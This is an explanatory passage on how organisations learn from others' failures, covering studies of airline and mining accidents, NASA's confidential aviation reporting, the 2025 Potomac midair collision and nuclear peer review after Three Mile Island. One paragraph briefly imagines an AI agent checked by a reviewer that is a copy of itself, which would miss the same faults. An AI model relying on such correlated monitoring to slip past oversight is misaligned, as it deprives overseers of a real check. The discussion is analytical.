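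Bennett and Snyder found the same problem in data on 41,704 liver transplants. With the actual records, hospitals seemed to learn from patients who died within a day of surgery. When they assigned the deaths to patients at random, the apparent learning roughly doubled. A simpler test compared each transplant with the previous one at the same hospital. If the previous patient had died within a day, the next was more likely to die too, by roughly 0.7 percentage points on a base of just over 1%. This result shows no sign of learning, though the estimate is imprecise.

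Bennett and Snyder list the airline, railway and launch studies from 2002, 2007 and 2010 among those that used similar methods. They don't claim to have refuted these studies, since each differs from the standard equation in ways that may reduce the problem. The launch study looks the most likely to be affected, because it counted both cumulative successes and cumulative failures. Haunschild and Sullivan's result on variety looks less likely to be affected, because they used a three-year window and measured the mix of causes separately from the number of events. Bennett and Snyder's paper won a best-paper award from its journal in 2026, and the committee wrote that without their remedies "qualitative studies are more informative" (Academy of Management, *Strategy Science Best Paper Award 2026*, 2026).

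Regression to the mean can also make chance look like learning. Suppose 1,000 identical mines each have a 10% chance of a serious accident every year. About 100 will have one this year, and only about ten of those will have another next year. The accident rate in those 100 mines would fall by about 90%, although no mine had changed anything. Researchers can avoid this mistake by comparing the 100 mines with the other 900, which would also have a 10% rate next year.

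Both problems are worse for studies of an organisation's own failures. A disaster at one mine doesn't mean that another mine reacting to it has just had an unusually bad year or come to the end of a run of success. The more serious problem for studies of vicarious learning is that whole industries improve together. American Airlines had 24.8 accidents per million departures in 1957–60 and 3.8 in 1981–86, and nearly every other large US airline improved over the same decades. Meanwhile, the total number of past accidents at other airlines could only rise. That total would be correlated with an airline's falling accident rate even if no airline had ever read about another's crash, because aircraft and regulation were changing too.

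A better test compares organisations exposed to different failures at the same time. Kim and Miner's comparison of local and distant bank failures comes closer to this than an industry-wide count does, because a national trend affects banks everywhere.

Regulation is a different kind of objection, because a rule written after someone else's accident is a form of learning. Passengers are equally safe whether an airline fixed a part because its engineers read a report or because the regulator ordered it to. But the reason matters to anyone who wants to repeat the success in another industry. If most of the improvement came from regulation, publishing accident reports without a regulator to act on them may achieve little.

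### From frequent failures to a catastrophe

All these industries had many failures to learn from. About 9% of the launches in Madsen and Desai's data failed. The nine largest US airlines averaged 3.1 accidents and 18 serious incidents a year between 1986 and 1996. Haunschild and Sullivan combined fatal and non-fatal accidents partly because fatal ones were too rare to analyse alone. Their results therefore show that airlines reduced events in general, but only suggest that they reduced crashes that kill everyone on board.

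How far that extension holds depends on whether the barriers fail independently. Suppose lessons from abroad help the power company halve the failure rate of each of its three barriers. The number of single failures would fall by about half whether or not the barriers were independent. If they were independent, the risk of catastrophe would fall by a factor of eight. But if the reviewer still failed half the time after the first two barriers had failed, the expected rate of catastrophe would fall only by a factor of four, from one every two years to one every eight. That would be a real improvement, but the remaining risk would still be terrible. To do much better, the company would need to learn that its reviewer shares the agent's weaknesses. If every other company also used a copy of the agent as its reviewer, none of them could show it a safer arrangement.

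The causes must also be reasonably clear. Schulze, Barlow and Angus observe in *Learning from Failed Innovation Experiments* that research has shown organisations learning from failure where failures are rare and their causes fairly unambiguous. They consider it uncertain under what conditions organisations learn from experiments that often fail for unclear reasons. Investigators can examine a cracked engine part, but when a company cannot explain why its own new system failed, its competitors have even less evidence to learn from.

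Despite these objections, the evidence supports the modest claim that organisations sometimes improve because of other people's failures. It is strongest where the failure was visibly dangerous or close to home, and outside agencies were probably responsible for much of the improvement. How long the improvement lasts is much less certain. If Madsen's estimate of five years is even roughly right for other industries, and a kind of disaster happens somewhere once in fifty years, its lesson will have faded for about nine-tenths of the time between disasters unless someone has turned it into a rule that people still follow.

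## Confidential incident reporting in aviation

When an airliner crashes, investigators publish their findings, which other airlines can read. But often only the cockpit crew knows about a near miss, and they have a reason to keep quiet if they broke a rule. Since 1976, American aviation has tried to get crews to report near misses through *confidential reporting*, in which the receiver knows who reported but removes the identity before anyone else sees the report. The system grew out of a crash caused by a misunderstanding that another airline's crew had also had a few weeks earlier, but survived.

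### The warning that stayed inside United

On December 1, 1974, TWA flight 514 was approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, in weather that forced the crew to rely on instruments. A controller from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation and also runs air traffic control, cleared the flight for its approach. The crew then began descending from 7,000 feet to 1,800 feet about 40 miles from the airport, although the minimum altitude there was 3,400 feet, according to the FAA's account, *Boeing 727-231*. The plane hit a mountain in Virginia. All 92 people on board died, according to *Trans World Airlines, Inc. Boeing 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates air crashes.

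The captain had seen the 3,400-foot figure on his chart but decided that it did not apply, because he was not on the segment of the approach where the chart printed it. The NTSB (1975) found that the crew also believed a controller would not clear them for an approach until they were past all obstructions, and the captain did not ask. The Flight Safety Foundation recounts that the NTSB blamed the crew's decision to descend but traced that decision to unclear air traffic control procedures.

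In October a United Airlines crew had survived the same misunderstanding, but United warned only its own pilots. US Deadly Events' *1974 — Dec 1, TWA Flight 514 Flies into Mt. Weather, VA* reproduces a passage in which the NTSB called it "most unfortunate" that nobody could report such an incident freely and have it investigated. A TWA captain who had read United's warning would have had good reason to ask the controller how low he could descend.

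According to the same passage, however, the US Air Force and TWA itself had warned the FAA before the crash that pilots might take "cleared for the approach" as permission to descend without restriction. The FAA did not have United's vivid example of where this could lead. A reporting system would have spread the lesson among pilots, but somebody at the FAA would still have had to change the procedure.

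### Why NASA receives the reports

The FAA started a voluntary reporting programme on April 30, 1975, five months after the crash. But the FAA can fine pilots and suspend the certificates they need to work, so pilots who reported a mistake would be reporting it to an agency that could punish them. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency concluded that people would share more information if NASA received and analysed the reports instead. NASA employs aviation researchers and has no power over anyone's certificate. The two agencies signed an agreement that August, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976.

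This separation, which some proposals for reporting AI incidents copy, has a drawback. NASA cannot order anyone to repair a runway light or redraw a chart, so it can only notify the people who can get it done.

### What happens to a report

Suppose a controller tells a pilot to circle near a radio beacon and wait. She turns right, as her chart shows, but the controller's chart shows the circuit on the other side of the beacon, and she passes uncomfortably close to another plane. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* and the FAA's description of the programme show what would happen to her report:

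1. She fills in a form, online or on paper. The top part, the *identification strip*, holds her name and contact details. The rest holds her account of what happened.
2. NASA stamps the report with the date and time. Two analysts read it within five working days and decide how to handle it. The staff are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, so they are likely to see why the direction of a turn matters.
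3. If the hazard needs attention, an analyst removes the identifying details and sends an alert to the organisation that can fix it. Urgent hazards go out as "alert bulletins" and others as "For Your Information" notices. NASA also discusses some of them with the FAA in a monthly teleconference.
4. The analysts combine reports of the same event into one record and choose which reports deserve fuller analysis. One of them may telephone the pilot to clear up a detail.
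5. NASA returns the identification strip to the pilot and keeps no copy. It removes anything else that could identify her or the other people involved, and it destroys the original report.
6. The coded record goes into a public database. NASA may also print an excerpt in *CALLBACK*, a monthly newsletter that it has published since 1979 and that had about 33,200 email subscribers in 2023.

The order of these steps matters because NASA needs to know who the pilot is for long enough to call her. A short written account often leaves out the detail that explains the event. An anonymous form would protect her better, but NASA couldn't ask her follow-up questions.

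In a very similar case in 2023, an FAA office found, after an alert from NASA, that two charts disagreed about the direction of the holding pattern at a beacon called Gipper. The office expected to have them corrected by October. That year Los Angeles airport also agreed to enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots would not mistake a closed area for a taxiway in bad weather.

NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. By the end of 2023 it had received more than two million reports and issued 7,436 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. For 2014 to 2023, its list of alerts by subject adds up to only about one for every 600 reports. The reports have not necessarily become less useful, because airlines can now forward copies of reports that their employees have filed internally, and many of the reports NASA receives are probably about problems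 that somebody is already handling.

### The terms of the safe harbour

A *safe harbour* is a promise, within stated limits, not to punish someone who reports honestly and promptly. The FAA makes two such promises. One is that it will not use an ASRS report, or anything derived from one, as evidence in an enforcement action, unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the NTSB and the FAA, with the names still on them.

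The other promise covers violations that the FAA discovers for itself, for example because a controller saw a plane at the wrong altitude. The FAA may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if all four of these conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of qualification or competence.
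- The FAA has not found, in any earlier enforcement action, that the person committed a violation within the five years before the event.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a written report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

The identification strip that NASA stamps and returns to the pilot provides this proof. NASA then no longer knows who filed the report, and the pilot can decide whether to show the strip to anyone.

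Reporting gives pilots only limited protection from punishment. The finding of a violation stays on the pilot's record, so a second one within five years can lead to a penalty even if the pilot reports it at once. Air traffic controllers have a separate programme with its own terms. Pilots still seem to trust the system, judging by the number of reports, and the FAA maintains that nobody has breached confidentiality while NASA has run it.

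The terms also influence what people report. A pilot who thinks a controller noticed her mistake has a strong reason to file within ten days. Someone who notices a badly designed taxiway, but has broken no rule, has no incentive to report it beyond the hope that someone will fix it.

### What the reports cannot measure

Because people choose whether to report, the number of reports doesn't show how often something happens. Suppose planes come too close 200 times a year at one airport and 20 times a year at another. If pilots report one case in 20 at the first and half the cases at the second, each airport produces ten reports. The national total of reports is no better a measure of danger. It fell by 39% in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the fleet, and passed 100,000 again in 2023.

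Pilots also cannot report what they never noticed, and they seldom report gradual changes in their own habits, such as a growing reliance on the autopilot. According to Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, research links underreporting to the effort of filling in the form, fear of the consequences and doubt that anything will change.

The reports are much better at explaining how an event came about. Radar can show that two planes passed 300 feet apart, but not that one of the pilots had misheard an instruction or that each thought the other was going to turn.

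### Whether the system made flying safer

American airlines became safer. According to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, the United States had an air disaster every year or so in the 1970s but recently went 15 years without a major crash. AOPA credits changes in radio communication and the development of ground proximity warnings, which alert a crew when it is flying towards terrain. Such a warning might have saved TWA 514 even if nobody had reported the earlier incident.

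Other changes also overlapped with the reporting system. Aircraft became more reliable, and airlines began to analyse data from their flight recorders routinely. In 2007 government and industry launched a programme to combine such data with radar tracks and voluntary reports, and by 2024 it had more than 250 participants, including 45 airlines. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a joint body of government and industry, estimates that the risk of death on American commercial flights fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. But that figure includes the effects of new aircraft, new rules and much else, and nobody seems to have worked out how much of the fall was due to confidential reports.

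It would be hard to test whether the ASRS reduced accidents. It opened to all American pilots at the same time, so there is no group without it for comparison. Other countries started similar systems later, Britain in 1982, Canada in 1985 and Brazil in 1997, and in principle a researcher could check whether accidents fell faster after each date. But fatal crashes are rare within any one country, and all of these countries were buying the same safer planes.

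The remaining evidence concerns particular hazards. NASA counts what it produces, such as alerts, newsletters and 64 research studies, and it publishes some of the replies to its alerts. The replies show that airports and the FAA have corrected real faults after people reported them. Some of those faults would probably have contributed to a crash eventually. But the number of alerts doesn't measure how many accidents were prevented, and someone else might have found the same fault a month later.

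### The close calls over the Potomac

At 8:48 p.m. on January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Reagan National Airport in Washington. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. It was the deadliest American aviation accident since November 2001, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026).

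The helicopter was following Route 4, a published path along the river's east bank with a maximum altitude of 200 feet. Planes landing on runway 33, one of the airport's less used runways, descend across the same stretch of river. A helicopter at 200 feet over the shoreline would be about 75 feet below a plane on the normal glide path, and closer if it strayed towards the middle of the river. The collision happened at about 278 feet.

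With so little room, safety depended largely on *visual separation*, in which a helicopter pilot tells the controller he can see the plane and agrees to stay clear of it. That evening the instructor pilot in the helicopter twice said he had the jet in sight. The NTSB concluded that the helicopter crew never knew a collision was coming, and that the jet's pilots saw the helicopter about one second before impact. Other safeguards failed too. One controller was handling both helicopters and airplanes. He told the helicopter to pass behind the jet, but someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone button for 0.8 seconds and blocked the key words. The jet's collision-avoidance system announced traffic about 20 seconds before impact, but it was designed not to give climb or descend instructions below 900 feet.

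Helicopters and airplanes had been passing close to each other around the airport for years. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the final report, brings together records that different organisations had kept separately:

| Record of close calls between helicopters and airplanes near the airport | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Reports to the ASRS | 1988–2024 | 33 |
| Airline pilots' reports under their companies' programmes | February 2020–October 2024 | 85 |
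| Controllers' voluntary reports | January 2011–August 2023 | 26 |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | March 2013–March 2024 | 90 |
| Army near-miss reports | October 2019–February 2025 | 0 |
| Radar: less than 1 nautical mile apart and 400 feet in height | October 2021–December 2024 | 15,214 |
| Radar: less than 1,500 feet apart and 200 feet in height | October 2021–December 2024 | 85 |

The 15,214 close passes amount to about 13 a day. Many were probably legal and uneventful, with a helicopter pilot watching the plane the whole time, but the radar data do not show which ones. The 85 closest passes, about two a month, are harder to dismiss as routine.

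Each year, pilots filed about 18 reports under their companies' programmes, while radar recorded roughly 4,700 close passes. But the few reports were informative. One pilot landing on runway 33 told the ASRS that a helicopter pilot had confirmed seeing the plane and then appeared to turn directly into its path. Other pilots reported helicopters above their permitted altitude, or a single controller doing two jobs. Investigators later found these problems, among others, in the collision.

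### Why the warnings did not close the route

After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, controllers at the airport's tower formed a working group. It proposed moving or eliminating this part of Route 4, and repeated the proposal in later years. The FAA's air traffic organisation did not adopt the change, and members of the group recalled getting no explanation from senior managers. The group then asked the FAA to mark dangerous spots on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused, saying that "hotspots" were for movement on the ground.

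More than a decade before the crash, a near miss had led controllers to single out this section of this route. That is the best answer to the suspicion that the danger looks obvious only in hindsight. An alarming number alone would not answer it, because an agency that watches hundreds of airports will always have one on file about a place where a crash later happens.

The figures senior officials saw made Reagan National seem ordinary. Collision-avoidance systems gave their strongest warnings, which tell pilots to climb or descend, 13.9 times per 10,000 flights there, against a national average of 21.7, and the airport ranked 114th of 257. But those warnings are switched off close to the ground, including at the height where planes bound for runway 33 crossed helicopter Route 4. The weaker warnings do work at that height, and helicopters set off 5,328 of them on airline flights between 2021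 and 2024, but about half of the commercial planes using the airport did not record them. The FAA's monitoring also combined all the traffic at each airport, so the helicopter problem did not stand out.

The FAA had better data. One of its computer systems flagged 874 potentially risky encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, and staff reviewed them. Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, told Congress that the staff classified none of them as near midair collisions because they mainly checked whether anyone had broken a rule. A helicopter could pass very close to an airliner without breaking a rule if its pilot had agreed to keep clear. Nobody at the FAA routinely added up the close passes to see where they clustered.

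The Army knew even less. It did not take part in the national data-sharing programme, and the brigade's pilots had filed no hazard reports in the year before the crash. Defense Department policy required the Army to monitor data from its flights, but the requirement had no funding. After the collision, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026) reported that 49% of helicopters on Route 4 had exceeded the altitude limits at least once. When a helicopter set off an alarm in an airliner's cockpit, the helicopter's pilots often never found out. One helicopter operator changed its procedures after learning of its part in such events, so this information could have been useful to other operators.

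Fear of punishment was a smaller part of the problem. Controllers at the tower said they felt comfortable filing reports. But a former quality specialist there told investigators that managers had often discouraged reports because they made the tower "look bad", and that she had suffered retaliation for raising concerns.

Meanwhile, every safe pass made visual separation look more reliable. An experienced Army pilot admitted that he sometimes told controllers he could see a distant plane before he could, and the NTSB thought the instructor on the accident flight had probably picked up the same habit. Controllers came to expect pilots who reported a plane in sight to avoid it, because pilots nearly always had. The NTSB compared this with the "normalization of deviance" that Vaughan described at NASA before the loss of Challenger.

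### What the FAA changed afterwards

The FAA restricted the airspace immediately. On March 14, 2025, it removed the section of Route 4 beside the airport from its charts and barred planes from runway 33 and the airport's other short runway during certain helicopter operations. The NTSB had urged the FAA to close that section only while planes were landing on runway 33 or taking off in the opposite direction.

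The agency also began using radar data to look for similar conflicts at other airports with helicopter routes, although its published analysis left out Reagan National. In December 2025 it announced that a single safety management system would replace the separate ones in its branches. It also changed its position on cockpit equipment. In November 2024, two months before the collision, it had told the NTSB that it would not pursue further requirements for the technology that planes use to broadcast and receive one another's positions. At the NTSB's hearing, a senior official said the agency now supported requiring receivers on planes in busy airspace. In a simulation of the accident, a receiver with spoken alerts warned the jet's crew 59 seconds before impact, about 40 seconds earlier than the actual warning.

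The NTSB made 50 recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA. Two of these deal directly with the failure to use near misses. The NTSB wants the FAA to define close encounters objectively and publish a database of where they occur, so that an airline or Army unit can check a route itself. It also wants the FAA to notify both parties promptly after a near collision, while the data still exist.

In January 2026 the FAA told the NTSB informally that it had studied helicopter traffic around Reagan National in depth and had changed the route chart again. The FAA had not given the NTSB the study by the time the NTSB completed its report.

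## Peer review in nuclear power after Three Mile Island

NASA can warn an airport about a confusing marking, but it doesn't send anyone to check whether the airport has changed it. American nuclear operators use *peer review*, in which experienced staff from other operators inspect a plant and check, among other things, whether it has acted on warnings from elsewhere. The operators set up this system after the accident at Three Mile Island, which one such warning could have prevented.

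### The warning from Davis-Besse

In reactors like those at Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island, high pressure keeps the cooling water from boiling. A tank called the pressuriser, partly full of steam, holds the pressure steady, and a relief valve on top opens if the pressure rises too far.

When the relief valve at Davis-Besse stuck open in September 1977, water escaped, the pressure fell and emergency pumps started automatically. Some of the water in the reactor then boiled, and the steam pushed water up into the pressuriser, so the gauge there rose even though the reactor was losing water. The operators had learned in training never to let the pressuriser fill, because without its cushion of steam a surge in pressure could damage the pipes. So they turned the emergency pumps off. About 20 minutes later they realised that the valve was open and closed a backup valve. The reactor was running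 at only 9% of full power, and the core survived.

At Three Mile Island on March 28, 1979, the relief valve stuck open, the gauge rose and the operators cut back the emergency water within minutes. A control panel light suggested the valve had closed, but the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. This reactor was close to full power, and the operators left the backup valve open for more than two hours. In Atomic Insights' *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, a writer who knew about Davis-Besse remembers guessing the cause from a television report that Saturday, and not believing that the staff at Three Mile Island had never heard about the earlier event.

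President Carter's commission on the accident, led by the mathematician John Kemeny, found that the reactors' manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, had known enough to warn its customers. Relief valves had stuck open at its reactors nine times before the accident, but the company had not told the other plants. One of its senior engineers asked in February 1978 for clearer instructions on when operators could turn off the emergency pumps. Another department worried that the new instructions might cause a different problem, and nobody settled the question. The commission thought the engineer's warning could have prevented the accident.

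The warning also stalled at the NRC, the federal nuclear regulator. An NRC staff member wrote in January 1978 that the gauge could mislead operators, but the agency did not tell the plants. One of its inspectors pursued the Davis-Besse event for months and reached two of the agency's commissioners only six days before the accident. Mitchell Rogovin, a lawyer who led the NRC's own inquiry, found that no office there had the job of studying operating experience systematically. People at both the manufacturer and the regulator had recorded the event and interpreted it correctly, but they failed to pass the lesson on to the operators.

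### How the institute works

The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979. Claims Journal (2010) credits the idea to Carter's commission, but according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*, the companies incorporated the institute before the commission published its final report. Every American utility running or building a nuclear plant had joined by the end of 1980, and five years later the institute had more than 400 employees (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, *Learning by Accident?*, 1996).

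Suppose a relief valve sticks open at one plant today. The institute's system should work roughly like this:

1. The plant reports the event to the institute. Analysts there decide whether it could happen elsewhere, and if so they send the other plants an account of it with recommended actions.
2. About every two years, a team visits each plant for two weeks. It includes institute staff and experienced people from other plants. They watch the staff at work, review the plant's data and check whether managers have acted on the institute's recommendations.
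3. The team reports the plant's strengths and weaknesses, and the managers reply in writing with what they will do about the weaknesses.
4. The institute gives the plant a grade from 1, the best, to 5. It does not publish the grade or the report.
5. Once a year, the chief executives of the nuclear companies meet in a closed session and see the plants ranked from best to worst.
6. Insurers take the grades into account. Ellis, a retired admiral who was running the institute in 2010, lists insurance rates and pressure from the rest of the industry among the things that hold operators to account.

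The institute also accredits training programmes. David and colleagues note that the number of people who train nuclear staff rose eightfold between 1979 and 1989, while the number of plants rose by 66%.

Some of the help is informal. In 2006, the River Bend plant in Louisiana had to reduce power and shut down several times because of problems that could have affected its fuel. One of its operators called an Exelon manager he had met on an industry committee. Although Exelon competed with River Bend's owner, the manager spent a week at the plant and suggested changes that, according to Reliabilityweb, worked very well.

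The institute cannot close a plant. Its teams had criticised Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania for years, but the managers there changed little. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. The institute's president then wrote a scathing letter to the company, and its top executives left. His letter might have had much less effect if the regulator had not already closed the plant.

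### Why competitors help one another

The political scientist Joseph Rees gave the best-known explanation of why operators submit to peer review. In *Hostages of Each Other*, he argued that the companies came to believe a disaster at any one plant would damage all of them, so a careful operator had a selfish reason to care about a careless one hundreds of miles away.

The companies also share liability for accidents. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, all reactor owners contribute to the rest. The blogger Devanney, an advocate of nuclear power, calls this a "suicide pact" and thinks it drove the companies to found the institute. But in 1979 an owner's contribution could not exceed $5 million per reactor, and the claims from Three Mile Island never grew large enough to require any contribution. Shared liability better explains the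 companies' behaviour today, when the limit is above $150 million per reactor and a company with ten reactors could owe more than $1.5 billion for an accident at someone else's plant.

In 1979 the companies had more to fear from public opinion and the regulator. Three Mile Island's other reactor was undamaged but did not return to service until 1985. The NRC also made other plants with Babcock & Wilcox reactors shut down for changes. According to *Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Economics, Fukushima Reignites the Never-Ending Debate* (Cooper, 2012), no company ordered a new American reactor for more than a quarter of a century. The accident was not the only reason, because by 1978 utilities had already cancelled more nuclear capacity than they had completed.

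Shared danger isn't enough to make the worst operator improve, because a company that cuts corners keeps all the savings while the rest of the industry bears part of the cost of an accident. The ranking and the insurance rates penalize the company for some of that risk before anything goes wrong. Devanney says it would be nearly impossible to insure a plant outside the institute, so in practice, membership is close to mandatory.

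### Fewer unplanned shutdowns

Accidents like Three Mile Island are too rare to show whether the industry improved, so David and colleagues studied unplanned shutdowns. More than 70% of these began with a *scram*, a rapid shutdown in which control rods drop into the core. A scram protects the reactor, but it usually means something has gone wrong, and at high power it puts heavy stress on the equipment.

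They collected 5,349 periods of operation at 47 plants between 1976 and 1991. The 47 were all the American plants above a minimum size that had opened before 1976. A simple count of shutdowns would have been misleading, because plants spent more time out of service after the accident and a plant that is already off cannot shut down. So they estimated the *hazard*, the risk that a plant which has been running for $t$ days will have an unplanned shutdown at that point:

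$$h(t) = h_0(t)\,e^{\alpha + \beta x}.$$

Here $h_0(t)$ describes how the risk changes over a typical period of operation. The term $\beta x$ adjusts for factors such as how recently the plant refuelled, and $\alpha$ takes a separate value for each plant in each of three periods. If a plant's $\alpha$ falls by 0.69, its risk halves.

| | 1976–79 | 1980–85 | 1986–91 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average period of operation, in days | 26 | 33 | 53 |
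| Unplanned shutdowns per year of running time | 10 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Adjusted risk, with 1976–79 as 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.51 |

The second row is calculated from their figures. The third is their main result, with a narrow 95% confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.56 for 1986–91. Risk fell by a statistically significant amount at 27 of the plants, and no plant had a significant rise. Peach Bottom's two reactors did not improve significantly, and in the last period only the two at Turkey Point in Florida had a higher risk.

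The improvement continued after 1991. By the industry's count, a typical reactor had about seven automatic shutdowns a year in the early 1980s and usually none by the 2000s. Plants also produced more electricity. A plant's *capacity factor* is its output as a share of what it would produce at full power all year. According to a Reliabilityweb article by an industry consultant who used to work for Exelon, the American average rose from 48% in 1971 to about 90% in the decade before 2012.

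### What else could explain the improvement

Nuclear plants often run better as their staff gain experience. David and colleagues doubt that this explains much of the change, because improvement from experience usually slows after the first decade. At these plants it sped up, with the risk falling by 20% between the first two periods and by a further 36% between the last two, when most of the plants were in their second decade.

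They also argue that risk fell most at the plants where it had been highest, as expected if inspectors had concentrated on them. Of the 15 plants with the highest initial risk, 12 improved significantly, compared with only three of the 15 with the lowest. Regression to the mean could produce a similar pattern, but they think this implausible because the plants with unusually low risk did not get worse. However, if every plant's true risk had halved, regression to the mean would make the worst plants appear to improve by more than half and the best by less than half. Their estimates roughly match this, with average falls of nearly 60% at the worst plants and about 40% at the best. So the pattern is weak evidence that inspections worked. Regression to the mean cannot explain why the average risk halved, though, because nobody chose the 47 plants for their bad records.

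The institute's effect is much harder to separate from the regulator's. After the accident, the NRC inspected plants more often and required more detailed reports, and in the late 1980s it kept several plants shut for years. Rust and Rothwell (1995), in *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime*, treat the accident as a natural experiment in which regulation suddenly and permanently became stricter. The institute and the stricter regulation reached every plant at about the same time, so no group of plants had one without the other. David and colleagues describe the safety effort as led by the NRC. Devanney thinks the institute did far more good than the regulator, and a reader of his blog who had been through both kinds of inspection recalls that his plant would "bend over backwards" to please the institute but sometimes fought the NRC. These accounts cannot establish how much either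 of them contributed.

Companies also had a commercial reason to prevent shutdowns, since they had to buy replacement electricity whenever a plant stopped. David and colleagues estimate that the 27 plants with significant improvements saved $48 million a year by avoiding these purchases.

Financial incentives probably explain even more of the rise in output. The average capacity factor rose from about 56% in 1980 to only 66% in 1990, over the institute's first decade, and then to 88% by 2000. During the 1990s many states began to deregulate electricity, which let owners keep more of the profit from running plants well, and owners closed some of their worst reactors. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram estimated in 2012 that deregulation and the mergers that followed raised the output of the affected reactors by about 10%, mainly through fewer and shorter shutdowns. Shirley Jackson,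 then chair of the NRC, had warned in 1996 that competition might tempt companies to save money at the expense of safety. The economist Catherine Hausman later found no sign that safety had worsened at the plants that changed hands.

A plant that rarely shuts down can still have a serious accident. In 1976–79, Three Mile Island's other reactor had the lowest shutdown risk of the 47 plants, a quarter of the average, but it had the same valve flaw as the reactor that melted.

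### The hole in the reactor at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers repairing a cracked nozzle on top of the Davis-Besse reactor found a football-sized hole in the steel. Cooling water, which contains boric acid, had leaked through the crack for years, and the acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel, down to a stainless steel lining about a centimetre thick. If the lining had burst, cooling water would have poured out of the reactor.

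This time the warnings had reached the plant. Leaking boric acid had corroded the top of a reactor at Turkey Point in 1987, and the next year the NRC told all operators to look for such leaks. French engineers found cracked nozzles in 1991. After the operator of the Oconee plant in South Carolina found dangerous nozzle cracks in 2001, the NRC asked operators of similar plants to inspect their nozzles promptly.

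Davis-Besse had plenty of evidence of a leak. Rust kept clogging the filters of its radiation monitors, and a photograph from 2000 shows reddish deposits running down from the top of the reactor. The NRC's staff drafted an order to shut the plant by the end of 2001, but the agency let it run until February 2002. The plant's owner later admitted that employees had misled the NRC about earlier inspections, and paid $28 million to avoid prosecution.

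The institute's teams would have visited more than once while the acid was eating into the steel, but the plant kept running. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, concluded in 2004 that the NRC should also have found the corrosion. The record of a U.S. Senate hearing that year includes the GAO's report and the institute's response, a set of principles for a strong safety culture. Their advice that managers put safety before production is sensible, but the plant had already received much more specific advice about boric acid.

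### Flood warnings at Fukushima

After the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, operators around the world founded an international counterpart to the institute, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). The two remain close; the institute's chief executive is also vice chairman of the association's Atlanta centre, according to the NRC's *Special Plenary Session Transcript* (2026).

Tokyo Electric, which ran the Fukushima Daiichi plant, belonged to the association. The company had prepared the plant for a tsunami of 5.7 metres. In 2008 its engineers calculated that a large offshore earthquake could produce one of up to 15.7 metres. Managers doubted the assumptions behind this figure and asked a society of civil engineers to study the matter. The company told the regulator about the calculation on March 7, 2011. Four days later, a tsunami of about 14 metres flooded the plant and disabled nearly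 all its backup power, and three reactor cores melted.

The company could also have learned from near misses. In 1991 a seawater leak flooded one of Fukushima's backup generators. In 1999 a storm flooded the Blayais plant in France and disabled some of its safety equipment. Another Japanese company did respond to new estimates of tsunami heights, and had recently raised the wall around the seawater pumps at its Tokai plant when the 2011 tsunami struck. Enough of the pumps stayed dry to keep the reactor cool.

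The association's reviewers mostly examined how people ran a plant, rather than whether its designers had planned for a large enough tsunami. Japanese reactors looked good by that standard, with some of the lowest rates of unplanned shutdowns in the world. Japan also lacked a strong regulator, because the agency that oversaw safety belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. A commission appointed by the Japanese parliament concluded that the accident was man-made.

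Peer reviewers can share the blind spots of the people they inspect, so both may miss a problem for the same reason (a common-cause failure). If operators from similar plants had visited Three Mile Island in 1978, they would probably have approved of its training, because their own training had taught them the same mistake about the pressuriser. Even experienced reviewers would not have asked what height of tsunami a plant was designed to withstand if they assumed that its design was the regulator's responsibility.

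After Fukushima, the association extended its reviews to emergency preparation and some aspects of design, and decided to conduct them more often. Its reviews may matter most in countries with little nuclear experience. Blandford and May noted in *Lessons Learned from "Lessons Learned"* that many developing countries still planned to expand nuclear power rapidly after the accident.

### Secrecy and self-regulation

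People who live near a nuclear plant cannot find out what grade the institute gave it. In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group, asked the NRC for reports that the institute had shared with the agency. The NRC refused, and in 1992 a federal appeals court upheld the refusal because the institute had provided the reports voluntarily and did not normally make them public. The secrecy also prevents researchers from testing whether plants with poor grades later have more serious events.

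Defenders of INPO's confidentiality usually argue, much as advocates of confidential reporting in aviation do, that people speak more openly when their words will not appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. The public can also read the NRC's own inspection findings. INPO testified to the Senate that its evaluations were "fully complementary" to the NRC's oversight, which suggests that it did not see itself as a replacement.

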